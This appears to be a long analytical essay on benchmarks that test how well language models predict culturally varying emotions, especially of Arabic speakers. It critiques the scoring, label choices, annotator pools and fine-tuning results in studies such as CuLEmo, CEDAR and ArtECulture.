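When the prompt is in English and names no country, a model gets the same 400 questions regardless of which country's labels it is scored against. GPT-4's answers to this version matched the Mexican labels best (63%), followed by the American (58%), Emirati (55%), Ethiopian (48%), German (46%) and Indian ones (37%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also came closest to the Mexican labels. Belay and colleagues attribute low scores to cultures being scarce in the training data. That may be part of the explanation, but German culture is hardly scarce there,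 and a model that seldom answers "neutral" will do badly against German labels however much it knows about Germans.

### A score of 6% in Arabic

Ministral-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, matched 61% of the Emirati labels when prompted in English and 6% when prompted in Arabic. The English result was the best of any model on the Emirati questions.

The questions and reference labels were the same, and both prompts named the Emirates, so ignorance of Emirati life cannot explain the drop. Even random guessing among six labels would score about 17%. When Belay and colleagues merged the labels into positive, negative and neutral, guessing would have scored 33%, but Ministral-8B still got 6%. The model was probably not giving recognisable answers. It may have replied in another language or with words that weren't on the list, in which case the answer-extraction software would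 have found no match. A company that tested this model only in Arabic could easily mistake a language failure for a cultural one.

But the 61% is not evidence of cultural knowledge either. A program that always answered "neutral" would score 58% on the Emirati questions, just 12 fewer correct answers out of 400. On the German questions it would score 87%, while no model scored above 72%. Recall for each label would be more useful, for example how many of the 88 questions that Emiratis labelled "anger" the model also labelled "anger".

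### Naming the country in the prompt

Belay and colleagues conclude that naming the country is crucial. For the Emirates, their scores show a small and uneven effect:

| Model | English, no country | English, Emirates named | Arabic, no country | Arabic, Emirates named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-101 | 57% | 60% | 34% | 43% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40% | 48% | 45% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 48% | 51% | 54% |
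| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51% | 56% | 54% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 55% | 46% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 20% | 13% | 12% |
| Ministral-8B | 60% | 61% | 7% | 6% |

Ten models were tested in Arabic with and without a sentence in the prompt naming the Emirates. Six scored higher with it, but only Aya-101 gained more than three points. In English, the same sentence halved the small Llama model's score. The largest gain Belay and colleagues mention is 21 points for GPT-4 in Hindi, but their detailed scores show 40% with India named and 41% without.

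There are still good reasons to name a country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that people speak Arabic in countries with different values, so an Arabic prompt doesn't show which country is meant. Many people also have to use English at work but don't want a model to assume American values.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) varied the stated country and the prompt language independently to separate their effects, though it measured values, not emotions. Naming a country made the answers of all three models considerably more collectivist. Switching to the user's native language moved Claude further in that direction but Gemini the opposite way. A large change is not necessarily an improvement, because a model told that it lives in the Emirates may answer according to a stereotype, and its score will then fall if residents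 mostly feel nothing in particular.

The prompt "You live in the United Arab Emirates" also specifies only one person's culture, while many real cases involve two. For example, an Emirati manager may have to interpret a complaint from a German employee. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* argues that tests should specify the cultures of both the person expressing an emotion and the person interpreting it, and tries this on six models with 15 nationalities.

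### How CEDAR chose its cases

CEDAR contains only situations where language models predicted that cultures would differ. It draws on existing collections of customs and moral judgements, including ArabCulture, which native Arabic speakers wrote to test commonsense knowledge of Arab life. GPT-4.5 turned each item into a very short English story with a question about someone's feelings. The stories leave out places and nationalities, and another model removed most of the explicit emotion words. The process produced about 42,000 candidates.

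Three models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.5) then predicted the emotion in each story in every language. The researchers discarded stories that had no majority prediction within a language and stories whose majority prediction was the same in all seven languages. From each group of similar stories, they kept the one whose predicted emotions differed most in valence and arousal.

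At least five native speakers of each language chose among 14 labels: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise, amusement, awe, contentment, desire, embarrassment, pain, relief and sympathy. The reference labels did not use the models' guesses. For a story about relatives who greet each other with cheek kisses, speakers of Arabic, Hindi and Swahili chose "happiness", while Chinese and Japanese speakers chose "embarrassment". For a meal of spicy rice and soup with pork, Arabic speakers chose "disgust", while speakers of the other six languages chose "contentment". The pork example probably reflects religion more than language, since an Arabic-speaking Christian might enjoy the soup.

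Choosing cases this way lowers the scores. Suppose the three models predict happiness for Arabic speakers and embarrassment for Japanese speakers, but people in both groups choose happiness. The story would be in the benchmark only because the models were wrong about the Japanese speakers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash helped select the cases and were then tested on them, so some of their mistakes were built into the test. A score of 50% on CEDAR therefore doesn't mean that a model misreads half of all everyday situations.

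The filter also removes cases where models apply one culture's answer to everybody, which is what critics usually mean by Western bias, so CEDAR is likely to underestimate that bias. If the three models had answered "guilt" to the tipping question in every language, as GPT-4 did for every country, the filter would have discarded the question on the assumption that people everywhere feel the same about the situation.

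### Arabic scores in the middle

The researchers tested 17 models, most of them released in 2025 or earlier. These are the shares of text-only stories on which five of the larger ones matched the reference label:

| Model | Arabic | English | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50% | 62% | 34% | 30% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 58% | 53% | 36% | 43% |
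| GPT-4o | 47% | 54% | 45% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48% | 55% | 53% | 37% | 43% |
| Kimi K2 | 44% | 57% | 50% | 40% | 41% |

Of the 16 models that support Arabic, 15 did better in English than in Arabic, but 12 did worse in Japanese than in Arabic, and 11 did worse in Chinese. *Tears or Cheers?* concludes that the models have not learned non-Western emotional norms well enough. The English results fit this conclusion, but the results in other languages are harder to explain. Claude scored 16 points lower in Spanish than in Arabic. Qwen and Kimi both did better in Arabic than in Chinese, even though they come from Chinese companies that presumably had plenty of Chinese text to train on.

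Embarrassment may be part of the explanation. Japanese speakers chose it for 326 of the 1,166 stories and Chinese speakers for 248, compared with 225 for Arabic speakers and 166 for English speakers. Every model used the label less often than the annotators did, which could cause the most mismatches in the languages whose speakers chose it most.

Scores were generally lower when a situation came with a picture. In Arabic they ranged from 24% to 46%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest. Arabic speakers chose "contentment" for 119 of the 400 pictures, so a program that always gave this answer would score 30%, and three models scored lower than that.

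The language of the instructions also affected the results. The model Gemma 3 27B matched 30% of the Japanese labels for pictures with Japanese instructions, 44% with English ones and 39% with Arabic ones. *Tears or Cheers?* suggests that using the same language throughout may strengthen stereotypes about that language's speakers. More simply, the model may have handled the Japanese instructions or the Japanese list of emotions badly. Arabic instructions can't have taught it anything about Japan, so it already had at least some of the knowledge it needed to answer correctly when the instructions were in Japanese.

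### High arousal and missing contentment

CEDAR also examined which kinds of emotion the models favoured. It sorted the 14 labels into four groups by valence and arousal, then subtracted the share of human answers in each group from the share of model answers. On the text-only stories, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave unpleasant, high-arousal answers such as anger and fear 10.6 percentage points more often than people did. GPT-4o gave pleasant, high-arousal answers such as happiness and amusement 14.2 points more often than people did.

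The models tended to use calmer labels less often than people did. "Contentment" was the Arabic speakers' most common answer, for both pictures and text-only stories. Across all languages, GPT-4o used it 60% as often as people did for the stories and 56% as often for the pictures. Every model tested on pictures underused it. Results for the stories were less uniform, and two Qwen models used "contentment" slightly more often than the annotators. In English, the models' mix of emotions was close to the annotators', but in Arabic and Swahili it varied widely from model to model.

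The size of the bias depends on how the researchers sorted the labels. They counted embarrassment as a low-arousal state, although an embarrassed person may blush and want to run away. By the published figures, GPT-4o's total excess of high-arousal answers for the stories is about 12 points. If embarrassment counted as high arousal, the excess would fall to about 6 points.

The missing "neutral" label may account for more of it. Annotators who would feel little when a neighbour greeted them still had to choose one of CEDAR's 14 emotions, and contentment is among the mildest. If they used contentment as a substitute for "neutral", a tendency to assign a strong emotion to every story could explain both why the models underuse contentment and why GPT-4o and Gemini mostly answered "anger" for the calm character on the Arabic storybook page.

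The Arabic translation of "contentment" could also matter. The instructions to the models use *qana'ah*, which often means the virtue of being satisfied with one's lot, while an illustration in the paper uses *rida*, a more natural word for a contented feeling. But the translation cannot be the main cause, because the models also underused contentment in other languages.

One small model, Aya-Vision-8B, labelled far too many pictures "surprise" in Arabic, but not in other languages. The pictures were the same in every language, so poor vision is an unlikely cause. The model may have misinterpreted the Arabic stories or defaulted to *dahshah*, the Arabic word for surprise on the list. The measure also exaggerates such errors, because it divides the model's count by the human count, and Arabic speakers chose "surprise" for only six pictures. If the model used the label sixty times, the ratio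 would be ten.

### Whether prized feelings explain the bias

In *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006) showed that cultures differ in which pleasant feelings they value. They distinguished how people actually feel from how they would like to feel, and proposed that culture has more influence on the latter. After allowing for actual feelings, they found that European Americans valued excitement and similar states more than Hong Kong Chinese did, while Hong Kong Chinese valued calm more. Asian Americans valued excitement more than the Hong Kong group did and calm more than European Americans did.

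Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) attributed the difference to whether people want to influence others, which makes excitement more useful, or adjust to them, which makes calm more useful. Tsai, Louie and Chen (2007) studied storybooks as one way children learn which feelings to want.

The theory has held up well. In *A meta-analytic review of cultural variation in affect valuation*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025) re-examined the original claims using 124 datasets from different research teams, covering more than 31,000 people. They again found that ideal and actual feelings are distinct. However, *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, which compares Japan and Brazil, reports that Latin American cultures also value excitement over calm, so the pattern does not simply separate the West from everyone else.

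GPT-4o chose happiness and amusement more often than people did, which may be because models trained largely on American text have learned to predict excitement. This wouldn't explain why Claude chose anger 2.8 times as often as people did for the stories, since Americans don't prize anger.

The human answers in CEDAR don't follow Tsai's pattern either. English speakers chose "contentment" for more stories (264) than Chinese speakers (217) or Japanese speakers (163) did, and chose "happiness" less often than either group. CEDAR asks how people would feel, not how they would like to feel, so these answers don't contradict Tsai, but her findings are a weak basis for predicting CEDAR's labels. Her questionnaire also groups "content" with "happy" and "satisfied", and measures calm with words such as "peaceful" and "serene". None of these calm words is among CEDAR's labels.

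In a more direct test, *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) asked language models about ideal feelings. English prompts produced higher ratings than Chinese ones for excited states (4.52 against 4.12), as Tsai's work would suggest, but also for calm states (4.93 against 4.72), where it would suggest the reverse. The models seem to have generally rated pleasant feelings more highly in English, without reproducing the cultural difference.

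There is almost no evidence about Arabic speakers. The meta-analysis's supplemental materials list 12 participants as "Middle Eastern/Arab", eight as "Middle Eastern" and five as "Middle Eastern American", together less than 0.1% of the sample. Arabs may value calm as much as Hong Kong Chinese do, or excitement as much as Brazilians do. A developer who assumes that a culture values calm because it is non-Western would also be stereotyping.

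### Crowdworkers, translations and votes

The evidence for cultural error in these tests also depends on whether the annotators represent their cultures. Belay and colleagues required Mechanical Turk workers to live in the target country and have a strong record of approved tasks. They assumed that residents were natives or had adopted the culture, but a native Arabic speaker in Dubai may well be Egyptian or Jordanian. CEDAR's annotators qualified by native language, so "Arabic" covers an even wider group. *Measuring cultural commonsense in the Arabic-speaking world with a new benchmark*, from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, quotes a creator of the ArabCulture dataset who wants a model to respond to him as an Egyptian.

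Annotators with good approval records can still answer carelessly. CuLEmo's American labels include "joy" at the news that someone close has died. Having to remove your shoes before entering "a home" is labelled "anger", but the label is "neutral" when the wording is "someone's home". If the Emirati labels contain similar mistakes, some of the models' supposed cultural errors are correct answers marked wrong.

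Translation may have altered some questions. One question in CuLEmo is how you would feel on seeing a woman in "small pants" in the street. The phrase could mean shorts or tight trousers, and a translator has to pick one. The Emirati answer was "sadness" and the American one "neutral", but the two groups may have pictured different clothes. Native speakers' ratings of 100 CEDAR translations averaged 9.2 out of 10 for preserving the facts and 9.4 for fluency, so serious mistakes are probably rare there. Those ratings don't measure whether a story based on an Arab custom still seemed familiar after GPT-4.5 rewrote it in English and translated it back.

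The answer options had to be translated too. CuLEmo's Arabic prompt uses *farah* for joy, the one translation that passed Russell and Kayyal's test, but for guilt it uses *dhanb*, the old word for a wrongdoing. Most readers would still understand *dhanb* as guilt in a list of emotions. For "neutral", the Arabic prompt uses a word that means impartial, while the Hindi prompt uses one that means ordinary. An ordinary event can still move people, so the two options may lead to different answers.

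Majority voting can make a small difference between countries look like a complete one. Suppose three of five Americans would feel guilty about not tipping and two would feel nothing, while among five Emiratis the numbers are reversed. The reference labels are then "guilt" for the United States and "neutral" for the Emirates, and a model that answers "guilt" for both is marked wrong for the Emirates, even though the two groups differ by only one person. Belay and colleagues acknowledge that their majority vote excludes minority views.

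In CEDAR, about four in five text-only cases had a minority answer that the researchers considered valid. They rescored four models on these cases, accepting either of the two most common human answers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's macro F1 was then almost the same in Arabic (0.618) as in English (0.625), although its accuracy on all the stories had been 12 points lower in Arabic. GPT-4o still scored higher in English (0.759) than in Arabic (0.666). Much of Claude's apparent disadvantage in Arabic may therefore have come from choosing answers that some Arabic speakers gave but most did not.

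## Paintings seen by English, Chinese and Arabic speakers

Unlike a story, a painting can't change in translation, so researchers can show the same one to people in several countries and ask them, in their own languages, how it makes them feel. The storybook study asked what a drawn character was feeling, whereas here a model has to predict how a group of viewers said they felt.

*ArtELingo* (Mohamed, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2022) added 790,000 labels from Arabic and Chinese speakers to an existing set of English labels for about 80,000 works on the website WikiArt. Annotators picked the strongest feeling a work gave them and wrote a short explanation. The choices were contentment, awe, amusement, excitement, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and "other".

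The explanations help interpret the differences. One work shows a bare forest in black and white. An English speaker chose "sadness" and wrote that erosion and lack of water had killed the trees, and a Chinese speaker also found the dead trees depressing. An Arabic speaker chose "contentment" and praised the painting's detail. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that people feel most at ease in landscapes like those they grew up with. But the Arabic speaker seems to have responded to the artist's skill and the other two to the scene, a difference that could also arise between two people from the same town.

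Some differences are easier to link to culture. Mohamed and colleagues trained a model to predict from a caption which emotion speakers of each language would choose. For a caption about a woman without clothes, it predicted amusement for English and Chinese speakers and disgust for Arabic speakers. For one about a man who looked drunk, it predicted amusement for English speakers, excitement for Chinese speakers and sadness for Arabic speakers. For one about a girl with a cross stamping on the devil, it predicted awe for English and Arabic speakers and fear for Chinese speakers. These are predictions from captions rather than viewers' reactions, but the first two fit the disapproval of nudity and alcohol in some Arabic-speaking communities.

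The art was mostly Western. By Mohamed and colleagues' count, artists from Western countries made nearly 79% of the works on WikiArt, and artists from Arab countries made 0.6%. The Arabic-speaking annotators came mainly from Egypt and Saudi Arabia, where the researchers advertised at universities and invited students to involve their families.

A later extension added 25 languages for 2,000 of the works and treated Moroccan Arabic as a separate language. Its organisers explained the labels to annotators beforehand, because some of the positive ones mean different things in different cultures. The most common error reviewers found was choosing "something else" when the written explanation seemed to fit one of the eight emotions. They gave the annotators more training and had them choose again. This made the labels more consistent, but "something else" was the only answer that could show that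 the list didn't suit the annotators.

### A majority in every language

Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ArtECulture*, turned this material into a test for models. They wanted one reference label per language for each work, so they kept a work only if a majority within each language group (English, Chinese and Arabic) had chosen one emotion. Only 4,928 of ArtELingo's works, about 6%, met this condition.

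To reduce the Western bias, they added Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Indian and Islamic art from *VULCA-Bench* (Yu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2026), a collection of artworks and expert critiques. Three native speakers of each language labelled each work, and two more voted if the first three produced no majority. Of 2,783 works, 1,864 had a majority in all three languages. The finished benchmark has 6,792 works, 44% of them non-Western.

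English, Chinese and Arabic speakers had the same majority emotion for only 924 works (13.6%) and three different ones for 1,381 (20.3%). One disagreement was over a picture of someone alone watching the moon, which Chinese speakers labelled "sadness" because they saw loneliness, while English and Arabic speakers labelled it "contentment". On average, the majority emotion received 71% of the votes from English speakers, 76% from Chinese speakers and 70% from Arabic speakers. Chen and colleagues conclude that perception is consistent within each community but differs between communities.

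The agreement within languages is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers measured it only on works where a majority of annotators chose the same emotion. A majority is at least 67% of three votes or 60% of five, so even random answers would have produced agreement that high among these works. In ArtELingo's unfiltered test data, a work's most common emotion received only 47% of the English labels, 49% of the Arabic ones and 60% of the Chinese ones.

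With so few voters, majority labels can also differ between languages by chance. Suppose that 60% of people in every country feel contentment when they see a certain painting and 40% feel awe. The majority in a group of five will choose contentment about 68% of the time and awe the other 32%. Three such groups, one for each language, will all agree only about 35% of the time (0.68³ + 0.32³). The benchmark would therefore show a cultural difference for about 65% of such paintings, even though none exists.

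The actual figure of 13.6% is well below 35%, but chance agreement would also be lower for works that evoke three or four feelings about equally. Chen and colleagues could measure this by having a second group of Arabic speakers label the same works. In ArtELingo before any filtering, individual annotators agreed more with speakers of their own language than with speakers of the other two, which is better evidence that the differences are partly real.

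### How models from 2026 scored

Chen and colleagues tested 16 multimodal models on about 680 of the works. Each prompt named a culture and was written in that culture's language. The table covers six of the models and gives the share of works on which each one matched the reference label.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2% | 51.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.2% | 50.8% | 39.6% |
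| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.3% | 45.4% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.6% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Pixtral-12B | 52.7% | 17.1% | 27.7% |

All 16 models did best on the English labels, and all but Pixtral did worst on the Arabic ones. The highest Arabic score, 41.5%, came from Qwen3.5-27B, a model anyone can download, rather than from one of the best-known commercial systems. The tests date from August 2026 and don't cover later models.

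A perfect score is probably out of reach in any language. In the invented example, a model with exact information about how people felt would answer "contentment" and match the label of a five-person group only 68% of the time. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tried to calculate such a limit for English texts with about three annotators each. The estimated share of a model's errors that human disagreement made unavoidable ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the statistical method. Inoshita claimed only that the share was at least about a third. An Arabic score of 40% is therefore not as bad as it sounds, but nobody knows how much higher it could be.

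The comparison between languages is more informative. Chen and colleagues tested whether the prompt's language explained the differences by giving Qwen3.6-27B every combination of prompt language and target culture. Its score on the Chinese labels rose from 38.7% with Chinese prompts to 49.6% with English ones, which removed more than half of the gap between Chinese and English. Much of the model's apparent lack of knowledge about Chinese viewers therefore came from prompting it in Chinese.

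For the Arabic labels, the prompt language made almost no difference. The model scored 38.0% with Arabic prompts and 37.9% with English ones, both about 20 points below its English result. Arabic prompts did lower its score on the English labels by nine points, so they may have made the task harder while also indicating whose feelings the model had to predict. The gap was just as large with English prompts, so a failure to read Arabic cannot be its main cause.

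### Adding notes about motifs

Chen and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first, retrieval, leaves the model as it is and adds relevant notes to the prompt. They built the notes from the part of the benchmark set aside for training:

1. Gemini 3.5 Flash listed the motifs in each work, such as a full moon or a crane.
2. The researchers counted how often each motif occurred with each emotion in each language. If 40 works contained a full moon and the Chinese label for 22 of them was "sadness", sadness would have a share of 55%.
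3. Gemini received the motif, the culture and these shares, and wrote reasons why the motif might evoke its most common emotion there.
4. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 read the reasons alone and guessed the emotion. If either guessed wrong, native speakers reviewed the note.

This produced 8,439 notes, about a third of them for Arabic. When the tested model receives a new painting, it lists the motifs it detects. A search program then looks for a note on each motif for the target culture. If there is none, it uses the note on the most similar motif, provided the two are similar enough. The model then answers with these notes in its prompt.

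The counts in the second step come from people, but Gemini generated the reasons afterwards to explain those counts. The check in the fourth step tests only whether a reason fits the emotion, so a reason can pass even if no Egyptian viewer had it in mind. The annotators' own written explanations would have been a safer source.

Retrieval raised the overall score of every model. To find out why it worked, Chen and colleagues ran three controls on Qwen3.6-27B: the model reasoned from its own knowledge without notes, received notes chosen at random, or received notes on the right motifs but for the wrong culture. The last row shows the second remedy, fine-tuning.

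| What Qwen3.6-27B received | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 57.6% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| An instruction to reason from its own knowledge | 55.7% | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Random notes | 57.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| Notes for another culture | 54.9% | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| Notes for the right culture | 58.8% | 63.9% | 44.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 67.2% | 76.9% | 61.6% |

The correct notes raised the Chinese score by 25 points, but random notes raised it by 16. Random notes contain no useful information about the painting, but they do give the model examples of the emotions that are common in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues think this shifted its answers towards those emotions. About two thirds of the improvement in Chinese may therefore have come from this shift, and the remaining third or so from the notes' information about particular motifs.

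In Arabic, the correct notes added 6.2 points. Notes for another culture added 3.7, presumably because many motifs evoke the same feeling in several places. The other 2.5 points, or about 17 of the 680 works, depended on the notes being about Arabic speakers. There is little evidence that the model's stored knowledge of Arab culture helped. Asking it to reason from that knowledge gave worse results than doing nothing, perhaps because the reasoning led to stereotypes.

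### Training on the labelled works

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's internal settings, so Chen and colleagues tried it only on the 11 open models. Each training example consisted of a painting, a prompt naming the culture, the majority label and one annotator's explanation. The model learned to produce the label and the explanation from the painting and the prompt.

Training had a much larger effect than the notes. Qwen3.6-27B's Arabic score rose from 38.0% to 61.6%, and the gap between its English and Arabic scores shrank from 19.6 points to 5.6. The training changed neither the nine labels nor the annotators' answers, so the 14 points it removed from the gap must have come from the model's knowledge or how it tended to answer, not from a poor list of labels or careless annotators.

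Habit could explain much of this too. Before training, the 11 open models scored between 28% and 42% in Arabic. Afterwards they all scored between 58.6% and 61.7%, although some are more than four times the size of others. If the training had built on what each model had already learned about Arab culture, the models that had learned more would probably have stayed ahead. Instead, they all seem to have learned the same fairly simple pattern, such as which emotions Arabic speakers often choose for landscapes or portraits. The order of the languages also changed, with every open model now doing best in Chinese. Chinese speakers had agreed with one another most, which makes their answers easier to learn.

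Language models can have strong habits when they label art. Nightingale's *AI, Orientalism, and “Calm” Art* examines 132,664 works, of which GPT-4 labelled 56% "calm", including 89% of the Chinese ink paintings, some of which show battles or political satire. In a small test with 23 works, Nightingale added a sentence to the prompt telling GPT-4 not to default to "calm" or "contentment". GPT-4 changed 11 of its labels and stopped using "calm" altogether, although the added sentence cannot have taught it anything about painting.

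Chen and colleagues could test what their model learned from the Arabic labels by shuffling those labels among the training works and fine-tuning another model on the result. This second model would learn how often Arabic speakers choose each emotion but not which paintings evoke it. If its score rose nearly to 61.6%, the original training had mainly corrected how often the model predicted each emotion.

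Chen and colleagues also tested whether the improvement carried over to the pictures in CEDAR, the benchmark of everyday situations. Qwen3.6-27B's Arabic score rose from 27.8% to 36.3% with notes and to 38.5% with fine-tuning. In English, the notes lowered its score from 44.5% to 37.5%, while fine-tuning raised it to 49.8%. They take the gains from fine-tuning as a sign that the model had learned transferable knowledge of how cultures respond. But on the Arabic pictures, the original model had done worse than a program that always answered "contentment". Contentment is also the most common emotion in ArtELingo, the source of most of the training works, so a model that had only learned to choose it more often would have improved on both tests.

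The higher scores also do not show that the nine labels suit Arabic speakers. If viewers who felt something close to *tarab* chose "awe" as the nearest word, the model would learn to predict "awe" too. A list built from Arabic emotion words might reveal such cases.

### What readers thought of the explanations

Chen and colleagues also asked native speakers to judge the explanations. For 100 test works, three speakers of each language compared an explanation from the original Qwen3.6-27B with one from the fine-tuned version, without knowing which was which. Fine-tuning had made the model better at naming the emotion, but speakers of all three languages usually preferred the original's explanations: in 68% of the comparisons in Arabic (against 26% for the fine-tuned version), 76% in Chinese and 59% in English.

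After fine-tuning, the average length of the open models' explanations fell from about 31 words to 15. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on several different explanations for each work and learned to produce short phrases that would fit any of them. One fine-tuned model's explanation was only that the rocks and trees were very detailed.

That is close to what the Arabic speaker in ArtELingo wrote about the bare forest. The fine-tuned model may have been imitating its annotators faithfully, since people who label hundreds of pictures for a few cents each don't write long explanations. Readers may have preferred longer and more specific answers, whether or not these gave the real reasons for anyone's feelings.

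The same doubt applies to the explanations produced with notes. For a painting of a praying figure, the original model predicted fear of death for Arabic speakers. With notes, it described a monk whose meditation and earthy colours suggest spiritual calm in Arab culture. The label was now correct, but a praying monk might suggest calm to people in many countries, and mentioning Arab culture does little except make the explanation sound expert. Arabic speakers preferred the explanations with notes in 115 of 300 judgements and the original ones in 92, a difference that could be due to chance. The fine-tuned system best predicts what a museum's visitors will feel, but a museum that chose between these systems by reading their explanations would probably reject it.

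### Paintings that divide their viewers

The benchmark omits most paintings that divide people who speak the same language. It also omits works on which Arabic speakers agreed but English speakers did not, because a work needed a majority in all three languages. Religious paintings may be the most affected. They make up 10% of the works in ArtELingo with enough labels to compare, but 13% of the 2,000 that annotators disagreed about most. A viewer's culture might matter more for religious paintings than for still lifes.

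Agreement between annotators on a selected set of items describes only that set, as Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) show in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*. Three assistants labelled the emotions in Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, but one of them labelled only 184 of the 1,677 passages. The other two agreed more on those 184 passages than on the whole book (a macro F1 of 0.49 against 0.38), apparently because the third assistant had picked the easier ones. Likewise, a benchmark limited to paintings with a clear majority label is easier than a museum's full collection.

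Disagreement can also contain information that a majority label removes. Öhman and colleagues found that when one assistant chose anger, another chose disgust more than twice as often as usual, so the two were probably seeing much the same thing in a passage. When viewers of a painting split between awe and fear, half may have felt one and half the other, or nearly everyone may have felt both and had to pick. These cases look the same in ArtECulture because each annotator gave one answer.

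*MultiEmo-Bench* handles this better. Its 20 annotators per image could each select several emotions, and the benchmark keeps all their votes. More than half of the annotators chose the same leading emotion for only 47% of the images. A model can then learn to predict the whole distribution of votes, for instance that half of viewers will feel awe and a third fear. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, found that training on single labels could give the highest scores on F1, a standard measure, while training on shares of votes gave predictions closer to the real spread of opinion. Chen and colleagues list vote-share labels among their plans.

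The remaining votes come from a narrow part of the Arab world. Of the Arabic speakers who labelled the new works, 73.9% lived in Egypt. If the researchers assigned them to works at random, then for 83% of the works at least two of the first three voters would live in Egypt, enough to decide the label. The other two languages have a similar problem, since 69.1% of the new English-speaking annotators lived in Britain and 74.6% of the Chinese-speaking ones lived in China.

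Fine-tuning teaches the model to predict the majority labels of Egyptian annotators, so it may do well in Cairo and no better than before in Casablanca. The published scores would be the same whether or not it had improved in Casablanca. Chen and colleagues could test this by having people in Morocco, Iraq and Saudi Arabia label the 680 test works, then scoring the fine-tuned model against each country separately.

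## Pride, shame and guilt: models compared with survey answers

A psychological survey keeps every person's rating of every emotion, whereas the benchmarks of everyday situations and paintings reduce each group's answers to a single label. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the questions from a survey of Latin Americans and European Americans (white, non-Hispanic citizens of the United States). All six misrepresented European Americans on the survey's main finding, even though such models learn largely from English and Western text.

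### Emotions that connect people and emotions that separate them

Psychologists call an emotion socially engaging if it ties a person to others, and disengaging if it asserts the self. Friendly feelings and closeness are pleasant engaging emotions. Guilt and shame are unpleasant but also engaging, since someone who feels guilty usually wants to repair a relationship. Pride and self-esteem are pleasant disengaging emotions, and anger and frustration are unpleasant ones. One table in *Expressing Social Emotions* swaps anger and guilt, but the paper's text classifies them as here. So does *Varieties of Interdependence and the Emergence of the Modern West* (Kitayama, Salvador and colleagues, 2022), a review by several of the psychologists behind the survey.

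Valence and arousal do not capture the social difference between guilt and anger. Both are unpleasant, but guilt tends to lead to an apology and anger to a quarrel. When Japanese and Korean speakers sorted emotion words by similarity, the groups they made reflected social engagement as well as valence and arousal, according to *Properties of Central and Peripheral Concepts of Emotion in Japanese and Korean*.

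Short label lists leave out most of these emotions. Of the eight named above, Ekman's six and Plutchik's eight include only anger, though Plutchik's trust might count as engaging. CuLEmo also offered guilt, but merged shame into it. If one student who passes an exam feels close to her family and another feels proud of herself, annotators using any of these lists would probably label both "joy". Psychologists have often left out engaging emotions too. *Cultural Differences in Emotion Suppression in Belgian and Japanese Couples* points out that studies of emotion suppression across cultures have mostly asked about disengaging emotions such as anger.

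### What people reported

Salvador, Idrovo Carlier and colleagues surveyed 198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans for *Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America* (2024). Participants imagined doing well on an exam, doing badly on one, hearing good news about friends or family, and hearing bad news about them. For each situation, they rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions (the eight social emotions and four others, such as calm) while discussing it with people close to them. The questions were about gestures and facial expressions, so someone who felt proud but hid it should have given pride a low rating.

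Latin Americans and European Americans both reported expressing closeness and friendliness more than pride and self-esteem, and anger and frustration more than guilt and shame. The first gap was wider among Latin Americans and the second was wider among European Americans. As a result, Latin Americans on average reported expressing engaging emotions more than disengaging ones, and European Americans reported the reverse.

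### What the models answered

Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the survey to DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 32B and a small OpenAI model. Newer systems have since surpassed all six. They told each model it was a white American, a Mexican or a Chilean, and asked every question 190 times, using Spanish for the Mexican and Chilean versions. The table shows how many models matched each finding at a statistically significant level.

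| Finding among people | Models that matched | Models that reversed it | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin Americans express engaging emotions more | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| European Americans express disengaging emotions more | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Closeness and friendliness exceed pride and self-esteem | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| That gap is wider for Latin Americans | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Anger and frustration exceed guilt and shame | 5 | 1 | 0 |
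| That gap is wider for European Americans | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Latin Americans are more expressive overall | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| People express pleasant emotions more than unpleasant ones | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Every model wrongly portrayed European Americans as expressing engaging emotions more than disengaging ones, even though the models mostly put both the pleasant and the unpleasant emotions in the right order. An invented example with average ratings shows how this can happen.

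| | Closeness, friendliness | Pride, self-esteem | Guilt, shame | Anger, frustration | Engaging average | Disengaging average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Model | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

The model ranks closeness above pride and anger above guilt, as people do, but it rates closeness so much higher than people do that the order of the overall averages reverses. Something similar probably happened in most of the real models, because all six rated engaging pleasant emotions further above engaging unpleasant ones than people did.

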